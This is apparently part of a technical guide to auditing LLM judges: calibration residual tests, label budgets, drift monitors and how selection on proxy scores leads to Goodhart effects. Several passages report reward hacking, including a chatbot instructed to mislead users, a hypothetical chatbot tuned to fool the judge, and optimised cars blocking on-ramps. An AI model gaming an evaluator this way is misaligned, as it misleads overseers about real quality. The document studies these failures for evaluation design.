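This doesn't reduce the number of labels an audit needs. If the source has no bias and the standard deviation is 0.25, an 80 percent chance of passing takes about 54 labels for a margin of 0.10, 215 for a margin of 0.05 and 1,340 for a margin of 0.02. With fewer than about 420 labels, the interval is too wide for any source to pass with a margin of 0.02, even if the sample's average residual is exactly zero. If the source has a true bias of 0.01, an 80 percent chance of passing with the 0.02 margin takes almost 3,900 labels.

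The team should base the margin on the decision it has to make, and set it before seeing the labels. If B's calibrated lead over A is 0.08, a smaller bias can't change their order (again taking A's mean as right), so a margin just under 0.08 is enough. If the lead is 0.02, the margin has to be under 0.02. When both sources are new, the quantity to test is the difference between their average residuals. With 100 labels for each source, the standard error of that difference is 0.025 × √2, or about 0.035, though labelling both sources' replies to the same prompts can reduce it.

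### The Chatbot Arena experiment

Landesberg and Narayan ran the ordinary t-test, without an equivalence margin, on the benchmark that supplied their calibration results. They randomly chose 5,000 opening messages from English conversations on Chatbot Arena, then dropped 39 with missing or faulty probability data, which another part of the study needed. Five sources answered each of the remaining 4,961 prompts, for a total of about 25,000 replies.

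GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge and GPT-5 was the reference. Each graded every reply from 0 to 100, and the researchers rescaled the grades to 0–1. They fitted the calibration on one source, called "base", and tested it on the other four with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125.

| Source | Model | Instruction to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B | Be a helpful assistant | Supplied the calibration |
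| Clone | Llama 3.3 70B, different random seed | Same as base | Pass |
| Premium | Llama 3.1 405B | Same as base | Pass |
| Parallel universe | Llama 3.3 70B | Imagine several replies and pick the one that most improves the user's life | Pass |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B | Deliberately confuse and mislead the user | Fail: average residual −0.31, p < 0.001 |

The three passes are encouraging, but these sources are all closely related to base. The clone is the same model with the same instruction, so a failure there would have pointed to a fault in the method. Premium is a larger model from the same family, and the parallel universe source differs from base only in its instruction. None of the four comes from another company, whose models might differ more in style and in how the judge reacts to that style. The researchers limit their conclusion to "comparable policies".

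Another weakness of the reference in this experiment is that GPT-5 received the same instructions as the judge, which were to grade relevance, helpfulness, clarity and completeness. If both overrate a source's confident replies by the same amount, the residuals average zero and the source passes the test.

### How many labels the passes rest on

Landesberg and Narayan give the number of labels used in the test only as 25 percent of the replies. That is about 1,240 labels per source if they used the full set of prompts, or 250 if they used 1,000 prompts, as in some of their other results. Both numbers are above the 50 to 200 they recommend, and 1,240 is about six to 25 times as many.

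A team that follows the recommendation and gets three passes has much weaker evidence than the experiment provided. If the residuals had the same standard deviation as B's, a test at the stricter Bonferroni threshold would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias of about 0.024 with 1,240 labels, 0.053 with 250, and 0.12 with 50.

Even 50 labels would be enough to detect a bias of −0.31 almost every time. The software comes with a smaller sample of the same data, and there the unhelpful chatbot failed the test with just 50 held-out labels per source.

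An audit of 50 to 200 labels is least dependable for biases of intermediate size, but the experiment has no source with a reported bias between roughly zero and −0.31. Biases in that range do occur, such as the average residual of −0.065 that the researchers found when GPT-4o mini graded its own code. If the residuals had B's standard deviation, an audit of 50 labels would miss a bias of that size more than half the time.

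Larger audits also reduce the savings from using a cheap judge. GPT-5 labels for all 25,000 replies would have cost $55, or about 0.22 cents each. Judging every reply and labelling 250 of base's replies cost $4.05 before any audits, about a fourteenth as much. Auditing the other four sources with 200 labels each would add $1.76, keeping the total below a ninth of $55. With 1,240 labels each, the audits would add about $10.90, bringing the total to more than a quarter of $55.

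### The unhelpful chatbot's true level

In Landesberg and Narayan's paper, the unhelpful chatbot's "corrected value" of about 0.48 is probably mislabelled. They argue that the ranking holds despite the failed test because this value is still well below the roughly 0.75 of the others. But correcting for the bias means subtracting 0.31, so if 0.48 were the result, the calibrated mean before correction would have been 0.79, and the unhelpful chatbot would have ranked first.

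Their ranking results rule this out. Five sources make ten pairs, and four of these include the unhelpful chatbot. If its calibrated mean had been the highest, the method would have got all four wrong and ordered at most 60 percent correctly. With the unhelpful chatbot included, the method averaged 92 percent without reply length in the calibration and 94 percent with it. So 0.48 is almost certainly the calibrated mean before correction, and the corrected value is about 0.48 − 0.31 = 0.17.

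On this reading, the ranking stays the same, since 0.48 and 0.17 are both below 0.75. But the error in level looks worse, because the calibrated scores put the chatbot's quality at nearly three times its reference value.

The ranking stayed the same partly because of how the researchers made this chatbot. They told an ordinary model to mislead users, and they didn't train or select it to score well with the judge. The judge scored its replies lower than the others, but not low enough. If someone had tuned a chatbot against the judge until its calibrated mean reached 0.79, the same average residual of −0.31 would have put its true mean at 0.48, and the worst chatbot would have ranked first. The experiment shows that the test can detect a large bias in replies that are openly bad, but it didn't include a source that had learned to get high scores from the judge.

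### How the software reports an unchecked calibration

Many teams will skip the audit, so it matters what their evaluation software reports when they do. The earlier documentation promised that an LLM judge "gives you rankings" while the calibrated method "gives you certainty", and that the software learns the relation between judge and labels and "applies it everywhere".

Later versions are much more cautious. The documentation for *CJE* from version 0.11.0 includes an invented example in which two chatbots answer the same 20 prompts. Human raters have labelled ten of the replies from the current chatbot, "production", and none from its possible replacement, "candidate":

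| Chatbot | Labels | Estimated mean | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 10 | 0.786 | 0.696 to 0.876 |
| Candidate | 0 | 0.824 | 0.766 to 0.882 |

Oddly, the chatbot without labels has the narrower interval. Its interval accounts for the choice of prompts and for uncertainty in fitting the calibration, but not for the possibility that the calibration is wrong for this chatbot. An audit would test for that error. The software therefore marks the candidate's estimate "borrowed calibration" and lists its mean transport as NOT_CHECKED.

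It also reports how much bias would change the conclusion. The candidate leads by 0.038, so a calibration error of −0.038 for the candidate relative to production would erase the lead. The interval for the difference already includes zero, which the software labels "not evidence that they are equal". Even if the interval had excluded zero, the summary would have listed no "decision-ready winner", because the comparison would still depend on an untested calibration.

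An audit on held-out labels can return PASS, FAIL, INCONCLUSIVE or NOT_GRADED. The INCONCLUSIVE status matters because a small audit often can't distinguish a good calibration from a bad one.

The software suggests either running such an audit or labelling at least 20 random replies from the candidate. With those labels, the team no longer has to rely entirely on production's calibration, and the candidate's interval can reflect how little the team knows. But 20 labels would be a very weak test of the borrowed calibration. If the residuals varied as much as B's, the bias would have to be about 0.16, more than four times the candidate's lead, for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time.

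## Patterns in the residuals across scores, features and time

Chatbot C would normally pass the mean test however many labels the team bought, because its true average residual is zero. Its errors of +0.10 and −0.10 show up only when the team groups the labelled replies by score, by a feature of the reply or user, or by date, and averages each group separately.

### Residuals against the score

The team sorts the labelled replies by calibrated prediction and divides them into equal-sized bins, often deciles. It then plots each bin's average label against its average prediction in a reliability diagram. If the calibration is right, every bin lies on the diagonal. A bin's vertical distance from the diagonal is its average residual, and the team can apply the same t-test to it as to the overall average.

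Here is what C would look like with six bins, next to two invented chatbots with other common problems:

| Average prediction | Average label: C | Average label: ceiling | Average label: reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

C's points cross the diagonal, so its positive and negative errors cancel. A straight line through its individual labels would have a slope of about 0.5, so a difference of 0.10 between two predictions corresponds to a difference of only about 0.05 in quality.

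With a ceiling, quality stops rising at 0.80 but the score keeps rising, so choosing a reply scored 0.95 over one scored 0.85 does not change quality. With a reversal, that choice lowers quality, because the highest-scoring replies are worse than those just below them. When a team selects by score, errors tend to be concentrated among the highest scores, so it is worth labeling more replies there.

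A judge may also give its top score to replies of very different quality. If a third of all replies score 10 out of 10, those replies all get the same predicted label, even if they range from mediocre to excellent. Their average residual may still be zero, but the problem will be visible in the spread of their labels.

Isotonic regression can hide a reversal too. In the earlier example, it predicted 0.70 for replies scored 7 and 8, which left residuals of +0.02 and −0.02 respectively. A reliability diagram groups replies by prediction, so both scores fall into one bin, where the average residual is zero. The same happens in every pooled group, so an isotonic calibration always looks perfect on its own calibration sample. The team needs held-out labels, and it should bin them by raw score as well as by prediction.

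### How many labels each bin needs

Dividing the labels into bins makes each average noisier. If residuals have a standard deviation of 0.25 within each bin, and the team applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of bins, an 80 percent chance of detecting a bias in a given bin takes this many labels:

| Bins | Bias of 0.10: per bin | Bias of 0.10: total | Bias of 0.05: per bin | Bias of 0.05: total |
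|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 120 | 238 | 476 |
| 5 | 73 | 365 | 292 | 1,460 |
| 10 | 84 | 840 | 333 | 3,330 |

Suppose the team has 200 labels for C. Splitting them into halves gives t values of about +4 and −4, which is conclusive. With deciles, each bin has 20 labels and only about a 15 percent chance of failing, so the team would probably see one or two failing bins and no clear shape.

It can avoid this by fitting a straight line to the residuals, which uses all the labels at once. For C the slope would be about −0.5, with a t-statistic of about −4.8. A straight line can miss a curved pattern, though, such as when the proxy overrates middling replies and underrates the best and worst. A sensible approach is to start with the line and two or three wide bins, then buy more labels wherever something looks wrong.

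### Residuals against features

The same method works for reply length, formatting, language or type of user. The 100 audited replies from chatbot B had an average residual of −0.12. If the 50 longest averaged −0.20 and the 50 shortest averaged −0.04, the difference would be 0.16. With a standard error of 0.05, that difference would be unlikely to be due to chance, and most of B's problem would be in its long replies.

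The team could now ask B for shorter replies or include length in the calibration. The residual would then be Y − f(S, X), where X stands for features such as length. Landesberg and Narayan suggest a separate audit for each user segment or time window. If an audit fails, the team recalibrates for that segment or window, or makes no level claims about it.

Small groups need separate checks. Suppose 10 percent of a chatbot's users write in Korean, and the average residual is −0.09 for them and +0.01 for everyone else. The overall average is zero, which hides the problem. Testing the Korean replies separately could also miss it, because a random sample of 200 would include only about 20 of them, giving a t of about −1.6. The team would have to label about 61 Korean replies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias.

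A pattern like B's doesn't prove that the judge rewards length. Suppose a judge ignores length, but its scores are noisy and long replies happen to be worse. The noise makes the calibration pull its predictions towards the overall average, so it overrates the long replies, which are mostly below average, and their residuals are negative. Including length in the calibration helps in either case, but telling the judge to ignore length helps only if the judge was rewarding it. Testing for that requires changing the length of replies while keeping their quality the same.

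### Length and style bias in current judges

Researchers have reached different conclusions about how much an answer's length still affects judges' preferences. *Judging the Judges* used 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so a fair judge would call each pair a tie. It defines length bias as the share of pairs where the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share where the judge preferred the shorter one.

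Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot replies that humans had compared in pairs, the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two replies was below 0.011 for every judge. They suggest that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models.

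But all five judges from the padded-answer test were also among the 21:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer, padded pairs | Correlation of length and verdict, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The models are the same, so newer models can't explain the disagreement. The tests measure different things. The correlation also doesn't use the human labels. If the longer replies in MT-Bench were usually better, a fair judge's scores would correlate positively with length, and a correlation of zero would be a bias against length. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their one set of instructions and one measure.

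*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that grade answers about images, uses labels to measure length bias. It subtracts the judge's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right from its accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is right. A judge with accuracies of 65 and 85 percent, respectively, would have a length bias of +0.20.

Formatting mattered more than length in *Judging the Judges*. With the content held constant, the same five judges preferred answers with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) over plain prose by +0.10 to +0.76. To check whether markdown might simply be easier to read, two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. GPT-4o, at 53 percent, was close to the human rate. These are small samples from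 a single researcher, and all five judges date from 2024 or 2025. Still, gaps of 17 to 40 percentage points are a good reason to make formatting one of the first features a team checks.

### False patterns from searching many features

Searching features raises the risk of false alarms even more than testing several sources does. With 20 unrelated features, the risk is 64 percent. False patterns can also look large. Suppose the team divides 200 labels among 20 unbiased groups of users. Each group's average has a standard error of about 0.08, and the lowest of the 20 averages will typically be around −0.15, which is worse than chatbot B's.

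The Holm correction is a less conservative alternative to Bonferroni. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. *Judging the Judges* applied it to 20 tests of whether various remedies made judges more accurate. Five p-values were below 0.05, and the largest three of these were 0.0009, 0.004 and 0.011. The 0.0009 is below its threshold of 0.05/18 = 0.0028, but the 0.004 is above the next threshold, 0.05/17 = 0.0029. Three results therefore remain significant, which matches the abstract, although a later passage counts only two.

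Another solution is to search freely for patterns in half of the labels, then test any that turn up on the other half. The team has to write down the feature, the bins and the direction of the effect before it looks at the second half.

### Subtracting a feature from the score

Statisticians also use "residual" for something quite different. They predict the score from surface features such as length, subtract this prediction, and call what is left a residual:

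S − g(features), as opposed to Y − f(S).

The subtraction removes the part of the score that the features predict, whether that part was a bias or real information about quality, because it doesn't use the reference label.

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, tested this kind of subtraction on code. They took 353 short Python exercises and made four versions of each solution: correct or buggy, with or without comments. The labels came from unit tests. The proxy was a 2023 reward model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

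Correct code scored 0.158 higher than buggy code when neither had comments, but adding comments to the buggy code raised its score by 0.154. As a result, the model chose a correct solution without comments over a buggy one with comments only 50.7 percent of the time, which is about chance. When the correct solution had the comments instead, the model chose it 61.5 percent of the time, 10.8 percentage points more often.

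After the researchers subtracted the part of the score that formatting predicted, the rates were 58.6 and 55.0 percent, and the gap fell to 0.037. The average of the two rates rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent, so the subtraction spread the model's mistakes more evenly without making it much better at recognising correct code.

The correction was also fragile. When the researchers corrected for length alone, the effect of adding explanatory comments to correct code grew from +0.08 to +0.62. The model scored code higher when comments fully described what it does but lower when it had a single bare comment line, so no length measure could capture both effects. On three comment styles not used to fit the correction, the correction overshot on one, helped on another and made the third worse.

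Weon and Kang also ran four checks on current judges. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers to factual questions, surface features explained about 3 percent of the variation in its scores, compared with 31 and 36 percent for two older scoring models. The share was zero for three judges on the balanced code sample. All four results were below the 5 percent Weon and Kang required before attempting a correction. They consider four checks too few to show how common the problem is, and the checks detect only linear effects.

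Subtracting the effect of formatting does the most damage when format and quality are correlated. The researchers chose samples in which correct code usually had comments and buggy code usually didn't. The three judges still recognised correct code as well as before, but comments now predicted correctness and therefore the scores. For Claude Opus 5, the share of score variation that formatting explained rose from zero to as much as 71 percent. Anyone who looked only at that number would have concluded that the judge was badly biased. When format and correctness matched perfectly, the subtraction reduced the rate at which correct code beat buggy code by 27 to 33 percentage points.

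The subtraction can improve a score on difficult cases but make it worse overall. In a test that used questions about Wikipedia passages, it raised the chance that a right answer outscored a wrong one from 0.71 to 0.88 in cases where surface features pointed to the wrong answer, but lowered that chance from 0.93 to 0.84 across all cases. On another benchmark, the subtraction helped one group of examples and harmed two others, so anyone looking only at the overall average would have concluded that it did nothing. Weon and Kang recommend reporting an adjusted score next to the raw one and never in place of it.

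### Residuals against the date

To watch for drift, a team can label a few random replies each week and plot their average residual. Testing each week separately has a 93 percent chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year, and it may still miss a small, lasting change because each test uses only one week's data.

Factories had the same problem with machines that slowly go out of adjustment, and two of their methods carry over. Both use z, the week's average residual divided by its standard error. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up deviations beyond an allowance k and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h, as JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* explains for upward shifts. For falling residuals, the rule is

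new sum = old sum − z − k, or 0 if that is negative.

SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, gives k = 0.5 as the typical value, which suits a shift of one standard error, and uses h = 5 as its default. Lowering h to 4 would detect small shifts sooner but cause more false alarms.

The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent weeks more weight. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average (EWMA) Control Charts*, defines it as

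new average = w × z + (1 − w) × old average.

SAS's *EWMACHART Statement* gives the long-run alarm limits as ±L × √(w/(2 − w)). With w = 0.10 and L = 2.7, the values in an example from Rogue Wave's *EWMA*, the limits are ±0.62.

Suppose the team labels 25 replies a week, so the standard error is 0.05, and the judge becomes more generous after week 4:

| Week | Average residual | z | CUSUM | EWMA |
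|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | +0.4 | 0.0 | 0.04 |
| 2 | −0.03 | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 3 | +0.01 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 5 | −0.08 | −1.6 | 1.1 | −0.16 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −1.2 | 1.8 | −0.27 |
| 7 | −0.09 | −1.8 | 3.1 | −0.42 |
| 8 | −0.07 | −1.4 | 4.0 | −0.52 |
| 9 | −0.08 | −1.6 | 5.1 | −0.63 |

No single week reaches the usual threshold of 1.96, but both methods raise an alarm in week 9. The delay comes from having only 25 labels a week.

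### Re-scoring a fixed anchor set

The same alarm can have several causes. The judge may have become more generous, the chatbot may have picked up a style that the judge overrates, or the raters may have become stricter. To help separate these explanations, the team keeps a fixed anchor set of old replies with their human labels and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Neither the replies nor the labels change, so if the scores shift by more than the judge's ordinary noise, the judge has changed.

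Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this on two sets of human-rated texts, one of chatbot replies and one of summaries. Partway through each run, he replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. He calls this a version change, but it is also a switch to a different line of models. Most average ratings rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new items, his method detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each set.

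Li also tried an ordinary z-test on the anchors, repeated every time a new score arrived. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in 75 percent of the runs on chatbot replies and 67 percent of those on summaries. His own method places bets that the judge has changed, using a bankroll that starts at 1, and raises an alarm if the bankroll reaches 100. If the judge hasn't changed, the bankroll isn't expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, no matter how often someone checks. Li uses ten bankrolls, one for each direction of change in each of five rating criteria, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10 percent.

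Anchors are most useful when a judge becomes stricter, because the product then seems to get worse. When Li told the same judge to mark more harshly, his monitor for product quality often raised an alarm. The monitor then waited for up to 300 further items and attributed the change to the judge if the anchors' scores also shifted. It still wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 120 runs on chatbot replies, but in none of 120 runs on summaries.

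A monitor for the whole product can also miss a decline in one part of it. When Li simulated a mild quality drop in a single topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even with the expensive judge scoring 30 percent of items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same budgets, though not in every run.

Anchors can't replace new labels. If chatbot B adopts a style that doesn't appear among the old replies, the anchors' residuals stay the same while B's fall. The frozen labels also become outdated if users start to expect more. A team can check for this by mixing some old replies into the raters' work and seeing whether those replies still get the same ratings.

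*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed judge that people check every week. At least three raters label about 300 explanations, drawn from those the judge approved, sent back for revision or rejected, with extra weight on new catalogue items. The judge passes if its results lie within a band based on how much the raters differ. This avoids penalising the judge for cases that people also find hard, but careless raters make the test easier to pass. The judge stayed within the band every week of a large online trial, but people reading the explanations each week still found repeated failures that the agreement scores had missed, including gaps in the grading instructions.

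## How selecting on the score widens the gap

Teams usually act on a proxy score, for example by generating several replies and sending users the highest-scoring one, or by training a chatbot to score higher. Both are forms of selection, and selection favours replies that the judge overrates. Some of this overrating is harmless because a calibration already allows for it. The harmful part is what people usually mean when they cite Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

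### Regression to the mean

Suppose that a reply's score is its quality plus noise. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1. A reply that scores 3 probably owes its score to a mixture of high quality and lucky noise, and since the two vary equally, each accounts for half of it on average:

expected quality at S = 3 is 3 × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5.

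Anyone who reads the score as quality will overestimate quality by 1.5, and stronger selection makes the error larger. If a team picks the highest-scoring of 100 replies, the winner's average score is 3.55 and its average quality is 1.77.

The calibration corrects for this. Fitted on labelled replies from the same population, it is f(S) = S/2, so it predicts 1.5 for a score of 3 and 1.77 for the average winner. Its residuals still average zero, so a widening gap between raw scores and labels is not evidence that the proxy has failed. Selecting on the score still helps, because a higher score always means higher expected quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, describes this form of Goodhart's law as seemingly the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right discount.

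But the calibration has to be fitted on the same population that the winner is selected from. Suppose the team that picks the best of fifty prompt versions has versions whose true means have a standard deviation of only 0.01, while the judge's error in each mean has a standard deviation of 0.02. Then only a fifth of the variance in the judged means is real (0.01² / (0.01² + 0.02²) = 0.2). The winner will typically score 0.050 above the average version but be only 0.010 better. A calibration fitted on individual replies, whose quality varies far more, doesn't correct for this difference. If the error comes from testing each version on too few prompts, the team can remove it by scoring the winner on new prompts. If it comes from the judge's bias toward the winner's style, the team needs new labels.

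### Best-of-n and its distance from the source

The simplest kind of selection is best-of-n: generate n replies and keep the one with the highest score. To put it on the same scale as other methods, researchers measure how far the selected replies have moved from the original source, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This takes each selected reply, asks how many times likelier selection has made it, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. For best-of-n it comes to

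KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Let u be a reply's percentile by score among the source's replies. Without selection, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The winner's u has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n replies could win and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The KL divergence is the average of log(n × uⁿ⁻¹) over winners, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Since the average of log u is −1/n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

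With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. The formula assumes that no two replies tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that in general it is only an upper bound. For example, a model that answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability can move at most log 2 = 0.69 for any n. Long replies rarely repeat, so the formula is close to exact for them.

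### Rare errors that win

Selection does harm when it reaches outputs for which the score measures something other than quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes this as the central mechanism: strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

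It also does harm when the proxy's errors have heavier tails than quality has, meaning that enormous errors are more common than enormous quality. Suppose that quality again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a judge reports it perfectly, except that one reply in 1,000 happens to contain a phrase that adds 10 points. The correlation between score and quality is 0.95. Here is what best-of-n does:

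| n | KL distance | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 3.22 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 7.69 | 1.37 |

Among 1,000 replies there is a 63 percent chance that at least one contains the phrase, in which case a reply containing it is selected. Calibration would in principle fix this, but a calibration sample of 250 replies has only a 22 percent chance of including the phrase. If the sample doesn't include it, the highest labelled score will be around 2.8, and isotonic regression will predict a quality of about 2.8 for replies that contain the phrase, whose average quality is zero.

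### The result of "Catastrophic Goodhart"

That judge makes errors of only one size, so very strong selection eventually works again. At n = 10,000, about ten replies contain the phrase, the best of them is selected, and average quality is back to 1.5. Heavy-tailed errors have no maximum size, so stronger selection can always find a rarer and larger one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows.

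Developers who train a chatbot against a reward model usually add a penalty for KL distance from the original chatbot, hoping to keep the new one where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and proves that if the original chatbot's rewards are heavy-tailed, another chatbot can have an average reward as high as one likes and a KL distance from the original as small as one likes.

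Suppose a source raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds about c/t × t = c to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about c/t × log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. If reward is heavy-tailed, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. If quality is light-tailed, such a small shift can't noticeably raise average quality. This argument doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

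A second pair of theorems covers a team that accepts everything above a threshold, and these do require independence. As the threshold rises, expected quality falls back to the source's ordinary average if the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than quality's. Expected quality grows without bound if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction. With normal errors, the correlation between measure and goal weakens very slowly under selection, while with power-law errors it can turn negative.

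The theorem proves that a catastrophic source exists, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely produce a different one. They also looked for heavy tails in the rewards from two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chatbot looked approximately normally distributed, and a search for high-scoring strings of text found none with rewards extreme enough to matter. For one of the two models, the results on random text were more ambiguous.

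Checking for light tails isn't enough to clear a proxy, though, because light tails are only reassuring if the errors are independent of quality, which they probably aren't. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality is standard normal, and the score is exact for unusually good or bad outputs but noisy for those with quality between −1 and 1. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, yet nearly everything with a very high score is a mediocre output with large positive noise. Kwa and colleagues give the limiting quality as 0. It works out at 1, because outputs near the upper edge of the noisy band need the least noise to reach a high score, but with either limit, quality stops rising as the score increases. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case in which the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

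### Over-optimisation curves

The classic measurements come from OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed far more labels than people could supply, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-era language models against the proxies and tracked how the gold reward changed.

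The proxy reward kept climbing, but the gold reward rose, peaked and turned down. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, the gold curves fitted

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d).

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards, while proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

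They attribute most of the downturn to β, which they attribute to replies outside the proxy's training range. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may reward length without limit. The independent normal noise described above could lower the slope of the gold curve but never make it turn down.

KL distance can't be used to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain and the same decline. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, although this may depend on the training settings. Because the gold standard is itself a model, these curves leave out any gap between its scores and what people want.

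*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold measure.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied what Gao and colleagues could not, a clean law for the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion, with up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold reward was roughly proportional to

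√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL distance. The fit was very good, with an R² of 97 to 99 percent. The law implies that K should grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, where K is about log n − 1, that lets n grow in proportion to the data. The reward for doing so is small: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40 percent. The theory behind the law assumes that each reply's quality is independent of every other's, so a comparison reveals nothing about replies outside it. Real reward models do generalise, which makes the close fit a little surprising.

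### Finding the turning point

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) studied selection among finished replies, with no further training. They define the "hacking threshold" as the strength of selection beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and distance keep rising. For best-of-n and some related methods, they prove that as selection strengthens, average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once.

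That would make the threshold easy to search for, but the theorem requires quality itself to change direction at most once as the score rises, an unstated condition. The judge with the 10-point phrase violates it, since the winner's average quality rises, falls, then rises again.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates the threshold from a set of replies with both proxy and true rewards, so it needs labels. It can also tune a softer form of best-of-n, which picks one of the n replies at random but is more likely to pick those with higher scores. In a simulation with 60,000 replies to one prompt, the proxy was wrong only for the top 5 percent of scores. From about n = 50, the tuned soft version got 10 percent more true reward than plain best-of-n. In tests with trained reward models, some proxies matched the gold model so poorly that the best choice was not to select at all.

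A second proxy can add its own errors. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) considers a team that first filters replies with a safety classifier and then picks the one with the highest reward. The filter mistakenly passes a few unsafe replies, and if the reward model scores those highly, selection will favor them.

### Correlated proxies

Khalaf and colleagues say reward hacking begins once true reward peaks. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call a score a proxy if it correlates positively with true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, which here is the original source. They say reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. By their definition, the judge with the 10-point phrase causes no reward hacking at n = 1,000, because the average quality of 1.37 is still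 above the source's 0. By Khalaf and colleagues' definition, selection is already well past the peak. The *Correlated Proxies* definition suits a team deciding whether to optimise at all, while Khalaf and colleagues' definition suits a team deciding when to stop.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can influence everyone else. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes when cars drive normally. Optimised for speed, the self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps, so that traffic on the motorway flowed freely while the cars behind them never got on. The table gives the true reward in four of their settings (higher is better):

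| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with best χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, thousands | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing, thousands | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
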